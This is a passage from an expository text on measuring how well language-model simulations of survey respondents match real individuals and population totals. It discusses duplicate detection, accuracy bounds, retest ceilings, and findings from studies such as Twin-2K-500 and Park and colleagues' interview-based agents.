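In the examples so far, a simulated profile either exists among the real people or doesn't. This test becomes useless for long questionnaires, because almost nobody gives exactly the same answers as anyone else.

Slomczynski, Powałko and Krauze (2017), in *Non-unique Records in International Survey Projects*, looked for respondents who gave identical sets of answers within the same survey, leaving out details such as age and gender. Across 1,721 national surveys with 2.3 million respondents, only 5,893 records (0.26%) were identical to another, and more than 80% of these came from 14 surveys. In a survey from Ecuador in 2000, over 60% of the records had a duplicate. Slomczynski and colleagues treat such duplicates as a sign of poor data, not as evidence that many people think exactly alike.

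They explain the rarity of duplicates with a version of the birthday problem, the puzzle about how many people have to be in a room before two are likely to share a birthday. Answer profiles take the place of days of the year. If N people each answer k independent yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally likely, the chance that at least two people have the same profile is approximately

p ≈ 1 − exp(−N² / 2^(k+1)).

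The average survey in the collection had 1,330 respondents and 228 questions. Answers to many questions are related, so Slomczynski and colleagues assumed that only 76 of the questions, a third, were independent. Even then, a survey would need about 39 billion respondents to have a 1% chance of containing one matching pair. With 30 independent questions and 1,330 respondents, the chance is only about 0.08%.

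Two separate surveys of the same population, each with 1,330 respondents and a long questionnaire, will almost certainly have no complete profile in common, so the total variation distance between their observed profile shares will be 1. Comparing a survey with a simulation will give the same result, whether the simulation is good or answers at random. So although exact equality is the right definition of profile match for a whole population, researchers who have only samples need some way to judge resemblance.

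One option is to set a percentage of matching answers that counts as close. Survey researchers have argued about such a threshold for a different purpose, detecting interviewers who copy an interview and change a few answers. Kuriakose and Robbins analysed more than 1,000 public survey datasets in *Don't Get Duped* and treated a respondent's match with someone else on more than 85% of questions as a sign of likely fraud. By their count, in nearly one in five widely used surveys from major international datasets, more than 5% of records were exact or near duplicates.

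In *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (2016), Pew Research Center found the claim of widespread falsification poorly supported. Using 367 of its own international surveys, it related the rate of near duplicates to the number of questions, the sample size and the number of answer options, all of which affect how closely honest respondents resemble one another. Two strangers may agree on 85% of the answers in a short questionnaire about one subject, but they almost certainly won't in a long and varied one. A percentage that indicates a realistic simulated respondent in one survey could therefore mean very little in another.

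A better standard is how close the real people in the same survey are to each other. Kumagae and Kaneko's respondent coverage gap compares each real person's distance from the nearest simulated respondent with real people's distances from their nearest real neighbours. They calculate the distance between two respondents by averaging the differences between their answers. On a ten-point scale, for example, answers of 3 and 6 differ by a third of the range. For options without an order, the difference is 0 if the answers are the same and 1 if they aren't.

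The samples have to be of similar size, because everyone's nearest neighbour gets closer as more people are added. Distances also need checking in both directions, because a simulation may consist entirely of typical residents, each very close to some real person, while residents with unusual combinations of views have nobody like them in it. A simulation that is much closer to the survey's respondents than other real people are may have copied their records, so the extra closeness does not make it a better match.

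Distance also has a limitation, which the even-and-odd example shows. The simulated profile YNN differs by one answer from NNN, YYN and YNY, whereas any two of the four real profiles differ by two answers. If a survey reached only one person with each real profile, the simulated respondents would be closer to the real people than the real people are to each other. In a survey of thousands, every real person would have an exact match among the other respondents, while each simulated respondent would still differ by one answer from the nearest real person, so the error would be obvious. Real surveys with 100 questions are always more like the small survey. A large gap in distances is good evidence that the simulated respondents are unrealistic, but a small gap doesn't rule out errors in how they combine three or more answers.

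Exact equality is also too strict for person match, because people change some of their answers when asked again. A simulation of Anna should be judged against how closely Anna matches her own answers on another occasion. Ahn and colleagues estimated the retest ceiling, the best match any predictor could achieve given these changes, from answers the same participants had given to the same questions about four weeks apart.

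## How far accurate totals and accurate individuals can come apart

When a model makes one prediction for each person, its accuracy limits how wrong its totals can be. If a fraction *a* of the predictions is correct, the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions is at most 1 − *a*. For example, if a model is right about 90 of 100 residents, its estimate of support for car-free streets can't be off by more than ten percentage points.

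We can see why by replacing the residents' real answers with the model's predictions one at a time. A correct prediction changes nothing, while a wrong one moves a resident from one answer to another, which changes two of the shares by 1/N each in a town of N residents. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, so each wrong prediction adds at most 1/N to it. There are (1 − *a*)N wrong predictions, so the distance is at most 1 − *a*.

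Mathematicians call this the coupling inequality. A coupling is any way of pairing up the members of two distributions. *Stochastic interventions, sensitivity analysis, and optimal transport* (2024) includes a proof of the inequality and also proves that, for any two distributions, some pairing reaches the limit exactly. So nobody can tighten the limit of 1 − *a* without knowing something about which predictions are wrong.

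### What accurate individuals guarantee

High accuracy on individuals guarantees little about the predicted size of a small minority. If 90 residents support car-free streets and ten oppose them, a model that predicts support for everyone is 90% accurate but misses all the opposition. Another model with the same accuracy could identify all ten opponents but mistake ten supporters for opponents, doubling the predicted opposition to 20%.

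Accuracy on single answers guarantees even less about combinations of answers. The bound also applies to complete answer profiles, but there *a* is the share of residents whose whole profile is right. Suppose all 100 residents would say yes to each of ten questions, and a model predicts one "no" for every resident, spreading these errors evenly over the questions. The model gets 90% of the answers right, and each total is off by only ten points. But no simulated resident has the all-yes profile that every real resident has, so the distance between the joint distributions is 1.

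### What accurate totals guarantee

Accurate totals are an even weaker guarantee that the individual predictions are accurate. Suppose 70 residents support a measure, 30 oppose it, and a model predicts exactly 70 supporters and 30 opponents. If it identifies the right 30 opponents, its accuracy is 100%. If all 30 of its predicted opponents are really supporters, it is wrong about those 30 and about the 30 real opponents, so its accuracy is 40%. Any even percentage in between is also possible.

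If the most common answer has a share *m* of more than half, a model that matches the totals exactly must be right about at least 2*m* − 1 of the individuals. If no answer has more than half, its accuracy on individuals can be zero. For example, in an election where four parties get 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, a model could reproduce the result exactly and be wrong about every voter.

The same asymmetry is familiar in quantification, the task of estimating how common each category is in a collection, such as the share of tweets that support a candidate. On a yes-or-no question, a model can mistake some opponents for supporters (false positives, FP) and some supporters for opponents (false negatives, FN). Sebastiani (2018, *Evaluation Measures for Quantification*) points out that individual accuracy depends on the sum FP + FN, while the accuracy of the total depends on the difference |FP − FN|.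 The difference can't exceed the sum, which is the same bound as before, but it can be zero however large the sum is. Most classifiers are designed to keep the sum small, so labelling every item and counting the labels tends to give poor totals.

Errors that cancel out in one population may not cancel out in another. Suppose a model recognises 90% of supporters and 80% of opponents in every town. If two thirds of a town's residents are supporters, the errors balance and the predicted total is right. In a town with 30% support, for every 100 residents, the model recognises 27 of the 30 supporters but mistakes 14 of the 70 opponents for supporters, so it predicts 41% support. Its individual accuracy falls only from 87% in the first town to 83% in the second. *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) shows that, with fixed recognition rates, counting labels gives an unbiased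 estimate at only one true share. A researcher who knows the two rates can correct the total, here by calculating (41 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 30%, as long as the rates are the same in the new town.

### Why the best guess distorts totals

These examples place the errors where they would do the most or the least damage. A model designed to get as many individuals right as possible instead errs in a predictable direction, towards the answer most likely for each person.

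If the model has no information about individual residents, its best guess for each of them on the 70/30 question is "yes". It would be right for 70% of residents, but its predicted total would be 100% yes. If it instead drew each answer at random, with a 70% chance of "yes", its totals would be right apart from sampling noise, but its accuracy would fall to 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%.

Knowing something about the residents helps, but doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose the town has two equal groups, with 80% saying yes in one and 40% in the other, so the true total is 60%. The best guess is "yes" for everyone in the first group and "no" for everyone in the second:

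| Method | Accuracy | Predicted yes, group 1 (true: 80%) | Predicted yes, group 2 (true: 40%) | Predicted yes, whole town (true: 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess for each person | 70% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Random draws in proportion | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Best guess, adjusted to fit the total | 68% | 100% | 20% | 60% |

Best guessing gets the total wrong by ten points and turns a 40-point difference between the groups into a 100-point one. The last row shows a compromise that predicts yes for everyone in group 1 and for a random fifth of group 2. This corrects the town's total and lowers individual accuracy by only two points, but the group figures are still badly wrong. Someone who checks only the total and the individual accuracy would prefer this method to random draws, even though random draws are the only one of the three methods that gets the groups right.

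On a yes-or-no question, random draws are at most 12.5 percentage points less accurate than best guesses, and the gap is largest when the likelier answer has a probability of 75%. The conflict between accurate totals and accurate individuals disappears as the model gets better at distinguishing between people, because its best guess for each person is then nearly always correct. The conflict therefore matters most for opinions that are hard to predict from the information the model has about each person.

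### Rating scales

On a rating scale, a model can predict each person's expected answer, meaning the average answer of everyone who fits the description it has. No other prediction has a smaller average squared error. Expected answers also produce the right item mean, but they vary too little, as the law of total variance shows:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)]

Y is a person's answer and X is the description of that person given to the model. The first term on the right is the variation between people with different descriptions, and the second is the variation among people with the same description. The expected answer is the same for everyone with a given description, so expected answers include only the first kind of variation.

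Suppose the younger half of a town is evenly split between 3 and 5 on a five-point scale, and the older half between 1 and 3. If the model is given only people's ages, it predicts 4 for the younger residents and 2 for the older ones. The average prediction of 3 is correct, but the variance is 1 instead of 2, and no resident gives either of the predicted answers.

If a predictor has little information about individuals and gives each person their expected answer, its predictions vary much less than the real answers. With as little information as GPT-4.1 had in Ahn and colleagues' test (a squared correlation of 4.44%), the standard deviation of its predictions around the item means would be about 21% of that of the real answers.

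Measuring error by absolute rather than squared differences doesn't solve the problem. A common accuracy score for rating scales, which *Mind the Gaps* calls ordinal alignment, is 1 minus the average absolute error as a fraction of the scale's range. A model that predicted 3 for everyone in the town above would score 0.75, while one that drew answers at random from the town's true distribution would score only 0.625.

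Statisticians meet the same problem when they fill in missing survey answers. In a simulation in *Imputation is not prediction*, filling each gap with the value predicted by a regression gave a typical error of 0.725, while adding random variation around the prediction gave 1.025. The squared error roughly doubles, because the random draw and the missing answer each vary independently around the predicted value. But the method with the smaller error gives biased estimates of how variables are related, along with confidence intervals that are too narrow. (Drawing answers at random from a language model doesn't guarantee a realistic spread either. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, sampled answers for nine management experiments and often found a different spread from the human one.)

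### Probabilities instead of answers

The main reply to this is that the conflict comes from forcing the model to give one answer per person. If it instead gives each of 100 residents a 70% probability of saying yes, the probabilities add up to 70 supporters, with no need to guess or draw lots. With the two groups, probabilities of 80% and 40% average to the correct 60%. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes this method as "probabilistic classify and count".

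The same probabilities are also the best possible forecasts for individuals, provided that researchers grade them with a proper scoring rule. This is a way of scoring forecasts under which nobody can expect a better score than by giving the true probabilities. The Brier score is an example. In its simplest form it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower is better. If the true probability of a yes is *q* and the model says *p*, its expected score is

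q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The model can affect only the first term, which is zero when *p* equals *q*. If *q* is 70%, forecasting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21 and forecasting 100% gives 0.30. With absolute instead of squared differences, the scores would be 0.42 and 0.30, and exaggeration would pay. (Those are also the error rates of random draws and best guesses on the 70/30 question.)

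This reply is correct for true probabilities, but a model's forecasts can get closer to them on average while its totals get worse. Suppose one model gives everyone in the two-group town a 60% probability of saying yes. Its total is right and its Brier score is 0.24. Another model has learned how the groups differ but is ten points too high for both, with forecasts of 90% and 50%. Its Brier score is better, at 0.21, but it predicts a total of 70% instead of 60%.

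*Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) compared a model's probabilities with real shares on 20 two-option questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. The model was Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer option. For a randomly chosen panel member, Jev gave a 32% probability of having medical debt, close to the true share of 30%. It was less accurate about retirement accounts (69.7%, against a true share of 56.4%) and about whether people see men and women as similar in parenting (57.0% against 33.5%).

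Even when the overall figure was accurate, the probabilities for particular groups could be far off. Jev gave a 61.3% chance that a panel member sees men and women as similar in workplace abilities, and the true share was 63.3%. But for women who said they had traditional values, it gave 19.7%, when the true share was 62.4%. On these questions about men and women, Jev's average Brier score was better when it was given only a respondent's sex than when it was also told whether they had traditional values. Wu and Xiao tested one version of one model on selected questions, so the size of these errors may not be typical. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, the models also gave people's real answers lower probabilities than a simple prediction from demographics did.

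A model can give accurate probabilities for each question and still produce unrealistic combinations of answers, because drawing each answer independently ignores how a resident's answers are related. To avoid this, the model has to account for the answers already drawn for a resident when it draws the next one.

### When a system has to give one answer

A planner who wants totals can work with probabilities, but an assistant that casts Anna's vote in a residents' poll has to choose yes or no.

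Best guesses and random draws distribute mistakes differently. On the 70/30 question, with no information about individuals, the best guess is right for every supporter and wrong for every opponent, while random draws are right for 70% of supporters and 30% of opponents. Random draws keep the minority's share of the votes correct, but they give more people a vote they didn't want, and two residents with identical descriptions may get opposite votes by chance. A chatbot can sometimes avoid the problem by presenting several views, as Overton pluralism recommends, but a ballot can record only one.

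Educational researchers faced a similar choice decades ago. In large international tests, each student answers only some of the questions, so estimates of individual ability are uncertain. In *What are plausible values and why are they useful?*, von Davier, Gonzalez and Mislevy illustrate the difficulty with 20 simulated basketball players whose true success rates have a standard deviation of 9.5 points. They estimated each player's rate from ten throws and the average for the player's school, and these estimates had a standard deviation of 5.01. When they instead drew a rate at random from each player's plausible range, the standard deviation was 10.1 in one round and 10.0 in another.

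Such draws, known as plausible values, give accurate results for groups, but von Davier and his co-authors warn against using them as individual scores. The tests avoid this problem by not giving students individual scores. The method also requires the right range of possibilities for each person. *What can we learn from plausible values* explains that draws from the correct ranges would reproduce the population exactly, but in practice those ranges are unknown.

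### Individual accuracy and totals in ReliMap

*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, which presents the ReliMap framework, measures how accuracy for individuals and for totals changes as models get more information about each person. In four tasks, eleven models predicted which party Germans feel closest to, how people rate immigrants' effect on their country's development, whether people think religious organisations have too much power, and how Chinese social media users reacted to a collapse in Luckin Coffee's share price. The models gave one answer per person and always chose the most probable next piece of text, which is close to giving their best guess.

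More information generally improved both individual accuracy and the totals, with diminishing returns. But in the step-by-step results for three of the models, one improved while the other got worse in 18 of 69 steps (26%). Accuracy improved while the totals got worse in twelve of these steps, and the reverse happened in six. Some of the changes were under 1% and may be noise, but others were large. When Qwen3-235B received 80% of each German's profile instead of 60%, its accuracy rose from 38.3% to 38.9%, but its total variation distance from the true party shares also rose, from 0.132 to 0.188.

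The immigration example mentioned earlier, which comes from the same model, shows how this can happen. Accuracy rose by about 9% in relative terms, while the distance from the population grew from 0.197 to 0.218:

| Effect of immigrants | Real respondents | Model with 12.5% of profile | Model with 25% of profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very bad | 7.5% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Quite bad | 14.8% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
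| Neither good nor bad | 35.7% | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Quite good | 31.2% | 35.2% | 44.2% |
| Very good | 10.8% | 6.6% | 3.5% |

The model reduced its excess of "quite bad" answers but added an even larger excess of "quite good" ones. Best guessing probably doesn't fully explain this. With accurate probabilities and little information about individuals, a best guesser would be expected to overuse the most common real answer, "neither good nor bad", which this model chose far too rarely. The researchers also tried a setting that adds some randomness to the answers, but they report only individual accuracy for it, so it is unclear whether random draws would have improved the totals.

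At the accuracy these models reach, the bound of 1 − *a* still allows a large distance. Given complete profiles, Qwen3-235B identified the correct party for 41.3% of the Germans, which guarantees only that the distance is no more than 0.587. The actual distance was 0.154, because many of its errors cancelled out.

Simulating more people reduced the error but didn't eliminate it. For GPT-4.1 on the party question, the distance was 0.226 with 10 simulated people, 0.174 with 100 and 0.161 with 250. Random samples of the real respondents came steadily closer to the population as they grew, but the simulations levelled off after about 50 to 100 people. A larger sample reduces noise, but not the systematic errors the model repeats for each simulated person.

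## Do models give the right answer for the right person?

A model can be right about most people by predicting the majority's answer for everyone. Its accuracy on individuals therefore reflects both how well it predicts typical answers and how well it tells people apart.

This mixture explains much of the apparent conflict between published results. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in the first version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used two-hour interviews to simulate the people interviewed. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested simulated individuals in 19 new studies and found that their answers had an average correlation of only about 0.2 with the real people's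 answers.

### Typical answers and personal deviations

Ahn and colleagues split each answer into the item mean and the person's deviation from it. Suppose residents rate car-free streets 60 out of 100 on average, and Anna rates them 85, a deviation of +25. A model that predicts 62 for her misses 23 of the 25 points that set her apart from the average resident, even though a 23-point error may look tolerable on a 100-point scale.

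They score only the personal part, as in the reassignment test described earlier. If z_pi is person p's answer to question i, ẑ_pi is the model's prediction and z̄_i is the item mean, the score is

R² = Corr²(z_pi − z̄_i, ẑ_pi − z̄_i), over all pairs of a person and a question.

A model that predicts the item mean for everyone gets no credit, because its predictions contain no deviations.

Ahn and colleagues applied the score to four datasets, using models that earlier researchers had built. They also compared each model's ordinary accuracy with that of the item mean, calculated from other participants' answers to the same question:

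| Dataset | Model | Squared correlation of deviations | Model's accuracy | Item mean's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American National Election Studies, 2016 | GPT-3 | 10.77% | 75.3 | 76.6 |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 5.28% | 72.65 | 75.56 |
| Peng and colleagues' new studies | GPT-4.1 | 4.44% | 75.80 | 76.91 |
| SocSci210, a collection of social science experiments | Socrates, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 1.83% | 71.36 | 73.30 |

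Accuracy runs from 0 to 100, but its exact definition varies between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. In every row, predicting the average answer for everyone is more accurate than having the model answer as each person.

The item mean isn't a practical substitute for a model when nobody has yet asked people the question. Some of the models' shortfall also comes from misestimating the typical answer. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the model's average for a question was off by 8.6 points on a 100-point scale. But the comparison shows that a model can reach an accuracy of about 75 on these tests without any information about the individual.

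### Are people too inconsistent to predict?

If people's deviations were mostly random, a low score would not indicate a flaw in the model. Anna might rate car-free streets 85 today and 60 next month, and then nobody could have predicted today's rating from a description of her.

The Twin-2K-500 dataset makes it possible to check this. Toubia and colleagues put more than 500 questions to 2,058 Americans in four rounds and repeated some of the questions in the last one. Ahn and colleagues used 49 repeated questions, with a typical gap of four weeks between answers. Write a person's deviation as d₁ = s + e₁ on one occasion and d₂ = s + e₂ on the other, where s is the stable part and e₁ and e₂ are noise. If the noise is unrelated to s and differs independently between occasions, then

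Corr(d₁, d₂) = Var(s) / [Var(s) + Var(e)].

The correlation between the two occasions therefore equals the stable share of the variance. It was 0.612, so 61.2% of the variation in deviations was stable and 38.8% was noise. A predictor given every person's exact s would have a squared correlation of 61.2% with their answers, which is the retest ceiling. GPT-4.1-mini's squared correlation was 5.28%, about 9% of that ceiling.

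A participant's own earlier answer predicts their later answer much better, even though it is noisy too. The two answers correlate at 0.612, so the earlier one accounts for about 37% of the variance in the later one.

The stable part has two components. Some people give higher answers than others to most questions, and this general tendency accounts for 6.4 of the 61.2 percentage points. The other 54.8 points come from people's views on particular questions, as when Anna is keener than most people on car-free streets but less keen on bus lanes. The model recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the question-specific part, while people's earlier answers to the same questions recovered 58% of the latter.

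Participants' inconsistency therefore explains some, but not most, of the models' errors. The stable share depends on the time between their answers. Some participants may have remembered their earlier answers after four weeks, and opinions that were stable over a month may change over several years.

### Two verdicts on the same digital twins

Toubia and colleagues built digital twins of the participants from their answers. The twins predicted answers withheld from them with an average accuracy of 72%, which was 88% of participants' accuracy in reproducing their own answers.

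Peng and colleagues then invited the same participants to take part in new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, privacy and misinformation. They compared 1,784 people with their twins on 164 outcomes. To find out what the personal records contributed, they also ran the model with less information:

| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
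| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record of over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average absolute error as a fraction of the scale. Answering at random scored 0.629. The full record raised accuracy by only 0.014 over no personal information at all, and its advantage over demographics was too small to be statistically significant. (The correlation without personal information is above zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.)

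The 88% and the 0.197 correlation are compatible because they measure different things. When Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the original evaluation of the twins, the model reached 89.0% of people's own retest accuracy, but using each question's average answer as the prediction reached 92.6%. Most of the twins' apparent success could therefore have come from predicting typical answers. Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation across people for one question at a time, so predicting the typical answer doesn't raise it. Squaring 0.197 gives about 4%, close to Ahn and colleagues' result for the same studies.

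A correlation can also be misleadingly high if researchers calculate it across questions for each person. Suppose the average answers to three questions are 20, 50 and 80. Predicting those averages for everyone will produce a high correlation for most people, because most people also give their lowest answer to the first question and their highest to the last. Peng and colleagues point out that the first version of Park's study calculated its correlations this way, and that this is one reason its correlations were so much higher than theirs.

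Dividing a model's accuracy by people's agreement with themselves also causes a problem, because the result can exceed 100%. Suppose Ben says yes to more bus lanes 80% of the times someone asks him. Two of his answers will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a model that always predicts "yes" will be right 80% of the time, which is 118% of his consistency. So "85% as accurate as the person" does not mean 85% of the best possible accuracy.

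Predictions can also improve with little change in accuracy. For one outcome, how far participants felt a lack of control, using the full record instead of demographics alone raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues explain this with two people whose real answers are 2 and 4. Predicting 3 for both misses each answer by one point. Predicting 3 and 5 does too, but it also puts the two people in the right order. A researcher who wants to know which residents are most worried could use such predictions, but an assistant that had to state Anna's exact view could not rely on them.

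### Predictions from demographics

Many simulations use only a short description of each person. Wang tested such descriptions on 42 questions from the European Social Survey, with 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. The fullest descriptions used 20 background variables, including age, education, income and political position.

As mentioned earlier, adding the country's name to a person's gender, age and birth year raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Using only the country's name also gave 0.52, and fuller descriptions brought no consistent improvement.

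Within countries, the models hardly distinguished between people. The median correlation between simulated and real individuals was at most 0.028, while a simple regression on five demographic variables reached 0.210. The regression had the advantage of being fitted to the real answers, but its result shows that the demographics contained usable information. When Wang reran the same prompts, 95% of the variation among simulated people from the same country was random variation between runs.

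Accurate averages for a country also did not indicate accurate simulation of its individuals. Across the 42 questions, simulated averages correlated with the real ones at 0.91 for Switzerland and 0.75 for Israel. But the average correlation for individuals was higher in Israel (0.077, the highest of any country) than in Switzerland (0.014). The ranking reversed in this way for 232 of the 435 pairs of countries.

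Some of the failure came from the prompts, most of which gave only a range of numbers, such as 0 to 10, without explaining what the two ends meant. In a test with 22 questions, explaining the ends in words raised the median individual correlation from 0.010 to 0.079. The two models, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, were also small and about two years old, so the experiment is weak evidence about current systems.

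*When Synthetic Users Fail*, the benchmark of July 2026, includes more capable models. Its researchers gave Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models the demographics of real respondents to the General Social Survey (GSS) and the World Values Survey. They compared the models with a lookup table that returns the most common answer among other people with similar demographics, and with predictors trained on real answers:

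| Survey | Best language model | Lookup table | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Social Survey | 58.9% | 58.9% | 62.2% |
| World Values Survey | 27.7% | 38.8% | above the best language model |

The models' answers also depended on demographics much more than real people's answers do. Among real Americans, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, but in the simulated answers they explained up to about 67%. The larger models overstated the influence of demographics at least as much as the smallest one.

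Models look better in some comparisons. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) found average individual errors of 24.3 to 26.1 points for three inexpensive models on climate attitudes and behaviour in 62 countries, compared with 23.0 and 23.7 for two regressions. But a model can do well on average error by giving typical answers, so this near-tie is not evidence that the models could tell people apart.

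In all of these tests, the human answers limit how accurate any prediction can be. Two people of the same age, education and party often disagree, and no model can tell them apart if it is given only those three facts.

### Predictions from people's other answers

The Twin-2K-500 records contain far more than demographics, but they may still lack the information needed to answer a particular question. For example, personality scores and economic choices don't reveal much about whether someone likes jazz. On ten questions about participants' own support for policies, the question-specific part made up 55.7% of the variance in deviations, and GPT-4.1-mini recovered 13.4 percentage points of it. On 29 questions about other matters, the question-specific part made up 49.7%, and the model recovered only 0.4 points.

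Ahn and colleagues can't tell from this difference whether the records lacked the information or the language model failed to use it, but another of their tests suggests both. They trained a ridge regression, a standard statistical method for large numbers of predictors, on the same records. It reached a squared correlation of 15.35% in Twin-2K-500, compared with the language model's 5.28%, and 9.00% in the new studies, compared with 4.44%. The regression had an advantage because, unlike the language model, it could learn from other participants how the records relate to each target question, but its results show that the records held information the language model had not used. Even so, 15.35% is only a quarter of the 61.2% retest ceiling, so much of what was stable in people's opinions may not have been in the records.

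*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* tests how well models predict a person's answers when given deliberately relevant information. Using a telephone survey conducted after Taiwan's 2024 election, the researchers gave three models five demographic details about each respondent and their answers to 28 questions. The models then had to predict the respondent's answers to 14 other questions, each related to at least one of the 28. For example, they had to predict a person's trust in some institutions given their trust in others. The prompt also included the population's answer shares.

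The best language model, Qwen3.5 27B, got 52.1% of answers exactly right. Giving everyone the most common answer scored 46.6%, and a random forest trained on about 960 other respondents scored 58.3%. The language model improved on the common answer by about half as much as the random forest did, without seeing any other respondent's record.

The three models' success varied by subject. They averaged 67.2% on which party would best improve welfare, but only 23.3% on where respondents stood between independence and unification with China, where the random forest scored 56.1%. The researchers suspect that safety training made the models evasive on this sensitive subject. But two of the three gave answers more spread out than the real ones, which doesn't look like evasively choosing the middle of the scale.

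Newer models showed similarly modest gains in a Dutch study. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, used the LISS panel, which surveys the same Dutch households repeatedly. They gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 information from before 2023 and compared the predictions with people's later answers. In one of their two tasks, 500 people's answers to earlier one-off questionnaires served to predict their answers to the panel's regular questions in 2023. GPT-5.4's results were:

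| Information given | Answers matched | Distance from real answer shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background variables | 50.7% | 0.375 |
| Background and a summary of earlier answers | 52.1% | 0.338 |
| The same, plus earlier answers on similar subjects | 53.1% | 0.306 |

Personal information reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the models' and people's answer distributions (lower is better) by 42%, but raised the proportion of matched answers by only 5.3 percentage points. This is probably because different descriptions lead the model to spread its answers over more options, which brings the totals closer to the human ones even when the answers go to the wrong people. Gemini 3 Flash matched the most answers of the three models, at 53.6%. Jia and colleagues didn't compare their models with always guessing the most common human answer, so it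 is unclear how much of this accuracy required information about the person.

### Interviews and Claude Opus 5.5

The strongest evidence that models can match individuals comes from the revised version of Park's study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, one of Anthropic's newest models. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and views on society. The participants also answered surveys and played economic games for money, then repeated both two weeks later.

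According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), the original agents reached about 85% of people's own consistency with interviews and about 70% with demographics alone. Peng and colleagues had objected that, without access to the data, nobody could tell how far the interviews overlapped with the test questions. In the revised study, Park and colleagues removed test questions that substantially overlapped with an interview question or another survey question. They then compared predictions on 150 core questions from the GSS. The last two columns here are calculated from their accuracy figures:

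| Prediction based on | Accuracy | Share of people's own consistency | Share of the gap between common answer and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Person's own answers in the retest | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

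Predicting the same answers for every participant would reach 75% of people's own consistency, so a headline figure of 85% or 92% sounds better than it is. But interviews and survey answers together closed two thirds of the remaining gap, which typical answers alone can't explain. Park and colleagues also compared the simulations with a generic one that had no information about the person. The demographic simulation agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person only 61% of the time. The simulation using interviews and surveys agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

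The interviews helped partly because they contained some of the answers. The researchers estimate that the interviews state the answer to about one in ten scored questions and give a basis for inferring it for about four in ten. For instance, a participant who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. Accuracy was still 67.1% with only a random fifth of each transcript, so a much shorter interview might be nearly as useful.

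Richer information also made accuracy more equal across some groups. Peng and colleagues had found that twins were more accurate for people with more education and income. In Park's study, the largest accuracy gap between education groups was 6.9 percentage points with demographic prompts and 2.7 with interviews and surveys. The gap between political groups fell from 7.9 to 5.2 points, and those groups also differed by 5.2 points in how consistently they answered on the retest. But the gap between religious attendance groups grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

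The gains did not extend to behaviour in the economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics and 0.29 with interviews and surveys. Predicting the sample's average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed by 0.21. For personality traits, interviews and surveys together reduced the average error from 0.65 to 0.47 on a five-point scale. The demographic simulation's 0.65 was no better than predicting the sample average for everyone, although its reported correlation with participants' traits was 0.73.

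These results are closer to Ahn and colleagues' findings than they look from the headline figures. The GSS covers politics, religion and family, which are likely to come up in a long conversation about someone's life and opinions. In Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini also recovered most on policy questions. In both studies, results were much weaker on tasks further from people's stated opinions.

### Newer models and fine-tuning

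Tests of recent models suggest that better information has helped more than better models have. Given only demographics, Claude Opus 5.5 was about one percentage point more accurate than always predicting the most common answer. Adding interviews and surveys raised its accuracy by 12.4 points. With the same combined information, Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller open-weight model, scored 69.0%, only 3.8 points below Opus. In Peng and colleagues' studies, the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro explained less of people's deviations than GPT-4.1 did. Future models could still bring larger gains, but demographics alone will never contain most of what distinguishes people.

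Researchers have also tried to improve simulations by fine-tuning, which means training a model further on human answers. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' Twin-2K-500 answers and tested it on the new studies. Ahn and colleagues calculated that the spread of its answers to a typical question rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But its person match fell, from 4.31 percentage points of question-specific variation recovered by the original model to 1.71. In Twin-2K-500, light fine-tuning reduced GPT-4.1-mini's figure from 5.67 points to 0.52. Someone who checked only the spread in the new studies would have concluded that fine-tuning had made the simulation more realistic, even though the variation in GPT-4.1's answers had less to do with the people they were supposed to represent.

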